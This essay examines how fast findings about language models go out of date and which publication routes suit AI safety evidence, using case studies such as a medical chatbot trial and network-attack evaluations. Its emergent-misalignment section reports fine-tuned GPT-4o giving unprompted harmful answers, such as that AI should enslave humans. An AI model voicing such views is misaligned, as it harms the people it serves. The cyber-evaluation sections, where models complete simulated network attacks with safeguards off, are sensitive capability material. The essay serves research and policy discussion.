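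The 16-month average understates how long a typical finding lasts, because it leaves out the 28 findings that had not expired. According to Gubailovsky, about 60% of the effects were still visible two years after publication, so the typical finding lasts more than two years. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, exaggerates in writing that most of the claims are no longer true "after a few months".

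When a finding does expire after 16 months, journal review can take up much of that time. If a team posts a preprint on the day it submits the paper, then at the usual publication times the article would appear in Nature with three to five months left before the effect expires, in Science with about eight and in PNAS with nine or ten. The habit of overthinking arithmetic would have disappeared before Nature finished an average first round of review, which takes two months.

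This calculation counts from the preprint, and counting from the journal version gives a very different result. The choice also affects how the 16 months compare with model age. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) analyzed 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, that compared language models, and found a median model age at publication of 474 days, or 15.6 months. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026, and 69% of the 2026 publications tested models at least a year old.

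The two figures are almost equal, but model age is counted up to publication and time to expiry is counted from publication. If a team posts a preprint soon after a model's release, both periods start at nearly the same time, and a journal article that appears when the model is 15.6 months old comes out just as a finding with an average time to expiry is going out of date. If time to expiry is counted only from journal publication, the two periods add up to more than two and a half years. Many well-known findings about language models first appeared as preprints, so the shorter estimate is more plausible for much of Queen and Zou's list.

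Turner argues that Queen and Zou's own results would probably have become outdated during months of peer review, and recommends posting a preprint first. The exact percentages would certainly have been out of date, but the main conclusion might have held up better, because if the trends continued, some of the weakened findings would no longer have been true by the time the paper appeared.

### Embers of autoregression, before and after o1

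One research team checked whether its own finding still held in the next generation of models. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) started from the fact that developers train language models by autoregression, which means predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. They expected this training to affect the models' behavior even in tasks where probability should not matter.

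One task in "Embers of Autoregression" was to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The steps are the same for every message, so likely sentences should be no easier to decode than unlikely ones. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

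How common a task was also affected accuracy. GPT-4 was 42% accurate when translating English into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but 23% accurate with a rare form. The team tested five models on 11 tasks and found robust evidence that probability affected the models' accuracy.

PNAS received the paper on 19 December 2023, accepted it on 9 August 2024 and published it on 4 October, 290 days after receiving it. Two of the five models, Claude 3 and Llama 3, came out after submission, so they must have been added during review. As a result, the newest model in the paper was less than six months old at publication, but OpenAI had released o1-preview 22 days earlier.

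McCoy and colleagues claimed that some tasks and examples are harder for language models than others, and explicitly did not claim that models can't do these tasks. This wording made the finding less likely to go out of date as models improved. A higher score on the cipher would disprove a claim that models can't decode it, but the comparative claim fails only if the difference in scores between likely and unlikely sentences disappears.

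The team tested o1-preview within weeks and posted the results in October 2024 as *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. They used a dated snapshot of the model and, because it was expensive to run, only some of the original tasks. On many of these tasks, o1-preview did much better than the earlier models. But its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to generate more text when the answer was unlikely, which is further evidence that those examples were harder.

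Whether the effect on the cipher grew or shrank depends on the measure. The difference in accuracy between likely and unlikely sentences grew slightly, from 38 percentage points for GPT-4 to 45 for o1, so a relative effect size calculated from it would be above 1. But the effect weakened when measured as a ratio, from about four times the accuracy on likely sentences as on unlikely ones for GPT-4 to about twice for o1.

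McCoy and colleagues found that o1 still did better on common tasks than on rare ones when they made two of the tasks harder. On the original tests, o1 had scored about the same on both, but its scores were so high that they might have hidden any remaining difference. In one of the harder tasks, o1 sorted words that all began with the letter "i", and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the other, it decoded messages with less likely answers, and it did better with the common 13-letter shift than with the rare 12-letter one.

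o1 also sometimes generated more text on rare tasks than on common ones, even when its accuracy was nearly the same. It scored 100% on forming acronyms from the first letters of words, which is a common task, and 99.9% on forming them from the second letters, which is a rare one, but it used far more text on the rare version. On three of the five pairs of tasks, though, it used almost the same amount for both versions, so the evidence that rare tasks take more text is weaker than the evidence for the effect of likely answers.

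If the team had only repeated the original tests, it could easily have concluded that the effect of common tasks had disappeared. Queen and Zou's method carries the same risk wherever newer models score close to 100% on the original test. Their expired findings may include weaknesses that models still have but that the old tests are now too easy to reveal. The follow-up also tested only one new model, which OpenAI has long since superseded. To find out whether the pattern holds in late-2026 models, researchers would need tasks hard enough that those models get some wrong.

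## When is it fair to dismiss a study because its models are old?

Critics often dismiss a study by pointing out that its models are out of date. That may be true, but it takes two premises to turn it into an argument:

1. Current models differ from the tested ones on the thing the study measured.
2. The study's conclusion depends on that thing.
3. So the conclusion no longer applies to current models.

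A release date alone supports neither premise. A newer model may be much better at mathematics but no better at what the study measured. Even when both premises hold, they show only that the study is no longer evidence about current models. Showing that current models don't have the problem requires a new test.

The evidence needed to dismiss a study for using old models depends on the study. For a benchmark score, rerunning the benchmark on newer models is enough. The Stroop study attributes its result to the transformer architecture, so a critic would need to find a transformer that passes the test unaided. Studies of people using a model are the hardest to judge, because they measure what the person and the model achieve together.

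### The Oxford trial of health advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. Nature Medicine published the Oxford-led study on 9 February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each talked to one model, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two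 scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the course of action and better on conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. (Reiter's comparison of GPT-4o and Command R+ appears to come from this trial. If so, his ranges describe the average number of relevant conditions people listed, not how often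 they succeeded.)

The participants used GPT-4o between August and October 2024, when it was three to five months old. It was almost 21 months old when the paper appeared. Of the 483 days between the last conversations and publication, 202 passed before Nature Medicine received the paper, 171 in review and 110 in production.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports an objection from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that the participants had used only these three models. Axios adds that OpenAI had since upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, and that Command R+ is far less prominent than Claude or Gemini. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson similarly says that the company has phased out the tested model and that its current models are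 significantly better at answering health questions.

### Would a better model have helped?

The models' knowledge was hardly the problem in naming conditions, since they succeeded about 95% of the time on their own. In the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, said that "people struggle to get useful advice from it".

A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations, averaged across the three models, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Two people described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to an emergency room and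 the other to rest in a dark room. A model that asked how the headache began might have given both the right advice.

Second, when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of people included one in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

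Suppose a better model drew out every important symptom, so that a relevant condition came up in 95% of conversations, but people still used only half of the good suggestions. By a rough calculation, they would succeed about 48% of the time, which is roughly what the control group's odds imply for people without a chatbot. To beat a search engine, the model would also have to make fewer wrong suggestions or help people choose the right ones. Newer models may well do this, but a higher score on a medical exam would not show it. Bean and colleagues found that models could score above 80% on exam questions about a condition while the people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time.

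Roose's objection is stronger for the results on choosing a course of action. On their own, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so people who followed their advice perfectly would still often have chosen wrongly. A model with better judgement about urgency could help users even if it communicated no better.

Some evidence suggests that a later product still misjudged urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home. These were written cases, so the errors came from the system and not from details that users left out.

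### Looking for a retest

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with people using current models. The closest candidate is a Chinese trial sponsored by Huazhong University of Science and Technology. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it had 6,360 participants and finished on 1 July 2025, almost four months before Nature Medicine accepted the Oxford paper. Participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine, according to a copy of the entry on the website Syfrah. The comparison would be valuable, but the team does not seem to have published its results, and its models are no longer new either.

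Newer models may also behave differently in conversation. Andrew Bean, the Oxford study's lead author, told the New York Times that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, instead of relying on users to describe everything. OpenAI's spokesperson said current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the earlier version. That is relevant to the first premise, but it is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the questions come early enough or lead to better decisions.

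Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, looked at the order in which models ask questions and give advice. In July 2026 they sent four scripted patient stories to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One story opened with a short message about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and later revealed that the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin. Eight of the 12 first replies asked at least three questions that could affect how urgent the case was. But nine gave advice on home care before the patient had answered anything, and a patient who feels ill may stop reading after that advice.

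The researchers then added a short instruction to ask the important questions first. Cases of early home-care advice fell from nine to none, without any change of model. This partly supports Roose's case, because it suggests that developers can fix part of the problem easily. It also shows that a newer model may not include the fix. The test was small, with one run per combination and no real patients. Hua and colleagues also note that the OpenAI model name they used can point to different builds over time, so other researchers may not be able to retest the same build.

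Asking more questions may not be enough for a model to reach the right diagnosis. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), language models and resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The models took about twelve turns per case and diagnosed 27% correctly, while the physicians took about seven and diagnosed 48% correctly.

Simulated patients are a doubtful substitute for real ones, however. Bean and colleagues repeated their own trial with GPT-4o playing the participants, and these artificial users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. The scenarios on which they did well were not the ones on which people did well. A newer model that succeeds with simulated patients might therefore still fail with real ones. (The "old models" objection applies here too, since a newer model might imitate patients better than GPT-4o did.)

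The user's own knowledge probably matters as well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. The students may have known which details to provide and which suggestions to believe, but the two trials used different tasks, so comparing them can't establish why the students benefited.

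On this evidence, it is fair to object when someone quotes the 34.5% figure as a fact about ChatGPT today, but not to assume that the problem has gone away. Bean and colleagues similarly expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but considered it unclear whether real users would benefit. Their claim that "current generations of LLMs" do not seem to improve people's understanding was less careful, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT by the time the paper appeared. Their recommendation to test medical chatbots with real users does not depend on how good GPT-4o was.

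### Is a four-month-old test obsolete?

The physician Vinay Prasad took the objection much further, calling a June 2026 paper "already obsolete" because at least four months had passed since its last tests in February. The test dates match those of the Nature Medicine study by Vishwanath and colleagues, in which general-purpose models did better than two AI tools made for doctors.

The second premise holds here because the study's conclusion is a ranking of products, and an update to any of them could change it. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* treats the result as a challenge to the value of specialised tools, which matters to a hospital only if the result still holds when the hospital is choosing one. But Prasad's only support for the first premise is that time has passed. Newer general-purpose models might have increased their lead,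 or the specialised tools might have caught up. Four months is a good reason to recheck the ranking before buying, but it doesn't show that the order has changed.

Prasad also argues that doctors will choose medical AI more for its speed and access to patient records than for its accuracy. That objection is separate from the models' age and would apply equally to a study of current models.

The age of the models is a poor guide to which of the two studies to discount. The Oxford study used much older models, but its main finding may be harder to dismiss because it depends partly on how people describe symptoms and choose between suggestions, which a new model does not directly change.

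A four-month limit would also rule out nearly all journal research. Production alone can take two months, leaving about two for analysis, writing and review.

### Who has to prove what?

Developers release models faster than researchers can recruit participants and publish. If a new release were enough to dismiss a critical result, no outside study could ever count against a product, even if the fault remained. But people who ignore new releases will go on reporting faults that developers have fixed, such as GPT-3.5 inventing more than half of its references.

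Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life", because someone may release a system next week that invalidates the result. He also said that AI companies spend their time producing models that respond to observed problems. A study may go out of date because the developer acted on it, in which case the research was useful even though its numbers no longer describe the product. Fewer than half of the 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested had expired, so it would be a mistake to assume either that an old result still holds or that it doesn't.

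Julia Powles, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, is more concerned about the danger of dismissing outside research. She told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies, which leaves the people who study or regulate them at a great disadvantage. "Only" is too strong, since the Oxford trial was an outside check. Still, OpenAI's reply to that trial illustrates her concern. The company cited internal data about a comparison with a model it has phased out, and outsiders cannot examine that data.

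Most of Powles's argument supports studies independent of the developers, although Axios presents it as a case for peer-reviewed studies. Hua and colleagues posted their test as a preprint within about a month of running it. Peer review may catch mistakes in such a preprint, but it doesn't make the researchers any more independent.

It is reasonable to ask each side for evidence of what it claims. Someone who applies an old result to current models should explain why it would still hold, for example because people still leave out symptoms. Someone who dismisses the result should show that what the study measured has changed. A Brown University study mentioned by Axios tested GPT-3, Llama 3.1, Claude 3 Haiku and other models, and found that chatbots used for therapy may breach ethical standards. Developers can change how a chatbot responds to a distressed user, so improvement since then is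 plausible, but a critic who claims it should test a newer model with the same prompts.

Developers are often in the best position to supply this evidence, and it need not be expensive. The Oxford team paid its participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and collected its data in eight weeks. Staff, software and recruitment would add to the cost. A rerun would also need some new scenarios, because the original ones are now public and newer models may have seen them. Even so, a company that says its current model has solved the problem could afford to repeat the trial with real users and publish the results.

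## Do general-science journals suit evidence about AI safety?

Evidence about AI safety concerns the harm AI systems can cause and how well safeguards prevent it. Developers use this evidence to decide whether to release a model, governments use it to write rules and warnings, and researchers use it to choose what to study next. A year's delay affects each use differently.

Release decisions allow the least time for journal review. By August 2026, OpenAI had concluded from preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to attack well-protected systems with little or no human help. It responded by testing its safeguards more heavily. A journal article on the same question would have appeared long after the release.

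Lawmakers can usually wait longer, but not indefinitely. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts for policymakers, first came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow, and introduced shorter updates. The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma". As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* puts it, governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little has its own risks. Slow publication makes the dilemma worse because governments wait longer for evidence that applies less well to the models people use by then.

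Researchers lose the least, provided there is a preprint to read in the meantime.

### False reassurance and false alarm

An outdated finding that models can't do something dangerous gives false reassurance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A team that ran such tasks in March 2025 and published in April 2026 could have correctly reported that every model failed, but readers would have been wrong to assume that this was still true of current models.

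A new build of the same model can also overturn such a finding. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial network. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer build had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts by May.

The institute also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, then works out the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate continued, the growth during a publication delay would be

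growth = 2^(delay in months ÷ 4.7)

At this rate, the length of the tasks that the best model can handle would grow by a factor of about 3.3 during an eight-month delay. A paper reporting that the best model could handle 16-minute tasks would appear when the best model could handle tasks of about 52 minutes. But readers can't safely correct an old result by applying the trend, because the estimate of the trend also goes out of date. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which gives a factor of only two. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

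An outdated finding that models do something harmful can cause a false alarm if developers have since fixed the fault. A hospital may reject a useful tool, or a regulator may spend months on a problem that no longer exists. People who have heard several outdated warnings may also ignore a current one.

When the possible harm is severe, false reassurance is usually the worse mistake, because a developer may release a dangerous model without enough protection. OpenAI's response to its Astra results fits this reasoning. The company acted because it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof.

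### Emergent misalignment: what did review add?

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

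On eight test questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba Cloud model with public weights.

Fine-tuning on secure code or training a model to comply with harmful requests did not cause the problem. Nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

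The preprint was public by 25 February 2025, when the software developer Willison (2025) quoted its abstract on his blog. Nature received the later paper on 18 April, accepted it on 19 November and published it online on 14 January 2026, so review took 215 days and production took 56. An earlier version appeared in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, which gave specialists a peer-reviewed paper six months before Nature's readers had one.

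#### Two rounds of reports

The peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* contains two rounds of reports. Referee 1 liked the paper but wanted the authors to explain which hypothesis each experiment tested. Referee 2 asked whether training on other subjects had the same effect, what caused it and how developers could prevent it. Referee 2 also wanted a different name for "emergent misalignment", because "emergent" has another meaning in the study of complex systems.

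The authors added three sets of results:

- GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o on a second set of questions.
- Misaligned answers appeared at every temperature the authors tried. (Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.)
- Two new control groups strengthened an experiment in which the authors had fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model with instructions to be evil. Sequences from a model without those instructions had no such effect.

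GPT-4.1 came out four days before Nature received the paper and was nine months old when the paper appeared. The authors could not have used a newer OpenAI model even if the journal had been faster, because GPT-4.1 was still the latest one that outsiders could fine-tune when the authors wrote their second reply.

Review also made the paper clearer. Referee 2 had called the finding unsurprising because earlier research had shown how easily a model can stop refusing harmful requests. But the models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests. The authors rewrote the introduction to separate misuse, in which a person gets a model to help with something harmful, from misalignment, in which the model behaves harmfully without being asked. An expert referee had confused the two, so many of Nature's readers probably would have too.

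Referee 2's largest requests did not lead to new experiments. When asked about other subjects, causes and defences, the authors cited follow-up papers, and the editor agreed that they did not need to repeat the experiments on other subjects. The authors kept the name, partly because other papers were already using it, and defended it in the supplement. In their last report in the file, Referee 2 still had "substantial reservations" about accepting the paper.

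#### What other teams found first

Other researchers had answered many of Referee 2's questions by the end of June 2025, four months after the preprint. One team produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and careless advice about extreme sports, and saw misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Another team found the effect in reasoning models.

Researchers at OpenAI traced the effect to patterns of activity inside the model, including one they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active on unrelated questions. They also found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and that further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced it.

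The explanation is not settled. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a July 2025 preprint, treats the effect as an erosion of safety training, which is close to what Referee 2 suspected. But Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had never had safety training, so erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They advise caution about the exact rates in that test, because some answers could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

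#### What did the delay cost?

The delay did researchers little harm because they already had the preprint. In their second reply, the authors counted 72 citations in just over seven months and pointed to follow-up research from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

People who rely on journals and the press lost more. Nature's press summary, published by Nature Asia, said that it remained unclear how the behaviour spreads across tasks and that mitigation strategies were needed. Both statements were defensible, but the summary left out the partial explanation and the countermeasures from the previous summer, which the paper discusses.

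The January 2026 paper is a better guide to the subject than the February 2025 preprint, but much of the improvement came from work other teams did in between. Most of that work had appeared only as preprints, and Nature's referees may not have checked it.

### The AI Security Institute's network tests

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

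The AI Security Institute then built harder tests. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the first results on 1 December. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
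|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer build | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In the December tests, the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The results therefore don't show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

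If the institute had sent its April result to a journal instead, and review and production had taken eight months, as they typically do at Science, the article would have appeared in December. Its main claim, that a model had completed an attack on a weakly defended network, would still have been true. But readers would also have read that the institute didn't know how models would do against a stronger network, in the same month that two models beat such a network in every completed run. At Nature's usual pace, the article would have come out in early 2027.

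Businesses would also have lost months of warning. By June 2026, the UK government had cited the institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview in an open letter to business leaders, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). The government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* also refers to the institute's evaluations when describing how officials are exploring using frontier models to defend public services.

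Even the institute's test designers underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Zero Energy test range took five months to build, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Fast publication doesn't prevent false reassurance either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation available by September 2026, found that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one set of tests and none of the "Elite" ones. The institute's result doesn't contradict this, because Irregular used real software and hardware while the institute used a simulated network. But someone who took the "Elite" result to mean that well-protected networks were safe would have been misled by a report only a few months old.

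### How strong is the case for journals?

The best argument for journals is their independent referees. Referee 2 could recommend rejecting the misalignment paper, and the authors had to answer in detail. The institute also had outside input on its tests. It built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. But a journal referee might have insisted that the institute correct the setup error and repeat the runs before publishing.

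Journals also reach readers in other disciplines. Referee 1 argued that how models come to hold harmful values concerns society widely, so findings about it belong in broad journals as well as at specialist conferences. Writing for readers outside the field improved the misalignment paper.

A journal article is a permanent record with fixed dates and, in this case, published referee reports, whereas an institute can edit or remove a web page. This advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because preprint servers also keep dated versions, and Betley and colleagues stored their code in a public archive separate from Nature.

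Journals can also check developers' claims, but only when developers submit them. DeepSeek submitted a paper on its R1 model, and Nature featured it on the cover. The paper was still disputed after publication. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* is by a critic who went on to publish a critical review of the study's methods, ethical governance and scientific claims.

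Critics of journals worry about broad titles as well as delay. The misalignment paper does little to support the concern about titles, because the title of the 2025 version already referred to language models in general. The Nature title also says only that narrow training "can lead to" broad misalignment, and results from newer models can't disprove that this can happen.

Withdrawn models are a more serious problem. Other researchers can still repeat the Qwen experiments, but they can repeat the GPT experiments only while OpenAI allows fine-tuning of those models. The institute tested a pre-release build of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off, so neither outsiders nor a journal's referees could have rerun its tests, even on the day the results came out.

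#### Should researchers skip review?

Turner recommends preprints and suggests that researchers might skip review altogether if their results will be out of date by the time the first revision requests arrive.

The misalignment paper supports posting a preprint before review. The preprint led to replications and possible countermeasures within months, and review could still improve the paper afterwards. The argument for skipping review altogether is weaker. Turner's own example is a PLOS One study in which doctoral students did better than "generative AI" on some types of exam question, although the study tested only GPT-4o. The journal received the paper in December 2025 and published it in April 2026. GPT-4o was then 23 months old, and the journal's process accounted for only about a fifth of that time. Without review, the study would still have tested an old model, and a referee could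 at least have asked for a narrower claim.

Turner's advice makes more sense for a table of scores that will soon be obsolete, because months of review add little if the scores no longer matter when they are published.

### Which evidence fits which route?

| Route | Speed | Independence from the developer | Checks before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Days | Depends on the authors | None required |
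| Conference paper | About four months to a decision at NeurIPS | Depends on the authors, but referees are outsiders | Usually one round of review |
| Developer's report | Can appear before release | None | Mostly internal |
| Government institute's report | 18 days after testing ended for GPT-6.2 Astra | Separate, but needs the developer's cooperation | Internal, with chosen partners |
| General-science journal | Commonly eight months to a year | Depends on the authors, but referees are outsiders | Several referees, often more than one round |

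Only developers and government institutes can test models fast enough to inform release decisions. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it about a week later. Developers have the best access to their own models, but they also have a financial interest in the outcome, so a second test by an institute is valuable. In this case, the institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. But an institute that depends on developers for access is not fully independent, since a company could refuse to cooperate next time.

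Evidence of a new harmful behaviour should come out as a preprint first, so that other teams can test it and developers can start on a fix. Replication can then be more informative than a referee's opinion. It was also faster in the misalignment case, where several teams had reproduced the effect before Nature accepted the paper. Other teams may not try to reproduce a less striking result, and conference or journal review may then be its only careful check.

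General-science journals suit findings that need careful argument and will still matter in a year or two. These include explanations of why training produces harmful behaviour, methods for detecting it, and trials of how people respond to unsafe advice. A journal is also a reasonable place for a study of how to measure hacking ability, as long as the latest scores appear sooner elsewhere.

Journals are least suited to findings that current models can't do something dangerous. Such findings have to be retested whenever a more capable model or build appears, and an article that took eight months to publish can't provide the new test.

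## What can authors and journals do to keep findings usable?

An old finding can stay usable if readers can tell exactly what the researchers tested and judge for themselves how far the result applies, or if someone tests a newer model and shows that the result still holds. Better reporting helps readers make that judgment but can't replace the new test. Researchers have proposed remedies for every stage of a study. Many take little effort, but most have little evidence behind them.

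### Choosing models before the study starts

Authors who study a model can also test two or three earlier models from the same family. Readers can then see whether a problem is shrinking and make a rough guess about the next release. The guess may be wrong, because a developer can change its training method between releases, as OpenAI did with o1. The models should be similar in size and price, or readers can't separate progress over time from the effect of a larger model.

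Including a model with public weights gives the study a permanent reference point. If a team in 2030 finds that a problem has disappeared, it can run the old open model on the same questions. If that model still fails, the team knows that its own setup didn't cause the change. Authors need to keep the exact weight files and software settings, since compressed copies of a model may answer differently. Large open models need expensive hardware, and the reference model may be weaker than the ones most people use.

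Randomised trials are harder to keep up to date. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers either choose the newest model when they register a trial or treat the model as a replaceable part of the trial. The first option is simple, but they estimate that a trial takes one to two years from design to publication, so the model would still be old when the results appeared.

They do not explain how a trial with a replaceable model would work. The registered protocol could fix the participants, tasks and outcomes, along with a rule for switching models, such as moving to the developer's latest release every six months after a short safety check. After each switch, new participants would use the new model or join the control group, which would continue throughout. The researchers would compare each model only with people who joined the control group in the same period, because the public's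 habits may change too. Some medical trials already add and drop treatments in this way.

The main drawback is lower precision. If 600 people use one chatbot and about half succeed, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If they are split evenly among three successive models, the margin for each model is about 7 points. Ethics committees may also want to approve each switch. The design is only a suggestion so far, but unlike choosing the newest model at registration, it would help even if trials test old models mainly because trials are slow.

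### Saying exactly what was tested

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* introduced the GUIDE-LLM checklist in Nature Human Behaviour in June 2026. Under GUIDE-LLM, authors should avoid labels such as "ChatGPT" and write, for example, "GPT-4o-mini-2024-12-17 (OpenAI)". The core items also include the date of access, the exact prompts and whether the model kept earlier exchanges in memory. Authors should say whether they used the model through a website, on their own computer or through an API (a connection that lets a program query the model directly). In software engineering, Falessi (2025) and 21 other researchers recommend documenting the tools around the model as well as the model.

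These details can change a result greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems in SWE-benchVerified, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine downgrades, including weaker models, simpler software and no tools, would reduce that score to about 10%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and those three also involve a change of model, so the 10% figure is an illustration, not a test result.

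Gringras and Salahshoor propose their own checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test an existing model on a practical task. Its 13 items fall into four groups:

| Group | Items | What authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1–3 | Exact version, provider and means of access, dates of testing |
| Context | 4–6 | Why they chose this model from the developer's range, whether they claim to describe the frontier, a product in use or one tier of model, and what they compared it with |
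| Settings | 7–11 | Reasoning mode and effort, tools, surrounding software, prompting |
| Results | 12–13 | Sampling settings, number of runs, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence |

The three core items are the exact model version (item 1), the kind of capability the paper claims to describe (item 5) and, where relevant, whether reasoning mode was on (item 7). Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting all three takes about 500 characters, or two sentences. They propose that journals check for these items before review and reject papers that lack them. A paper that tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and claimed to describe the frontier would fail item 5.

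The checklist's separate specification has a different rejection rule, based on the version and the test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two rules. The test date seems worth adding to the core, because a name such as ChatGPT can cover several builds and stating the date takes only a few words.

Suppose an abstract contains this invented sentence:

> Large language models miss dangerous drug interactions.

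A dated version could read:

> In March 2026, Model A (January 2026 snapshot, reasoning on, no web search) missed 38 of 100 dangerous drug interactions in written cases. Its developer also offered a more capable model at a higher price.

The second version covers all three core items and the month of testing in just over 200 characters. The title would need the same change.

### Iacono's six practices

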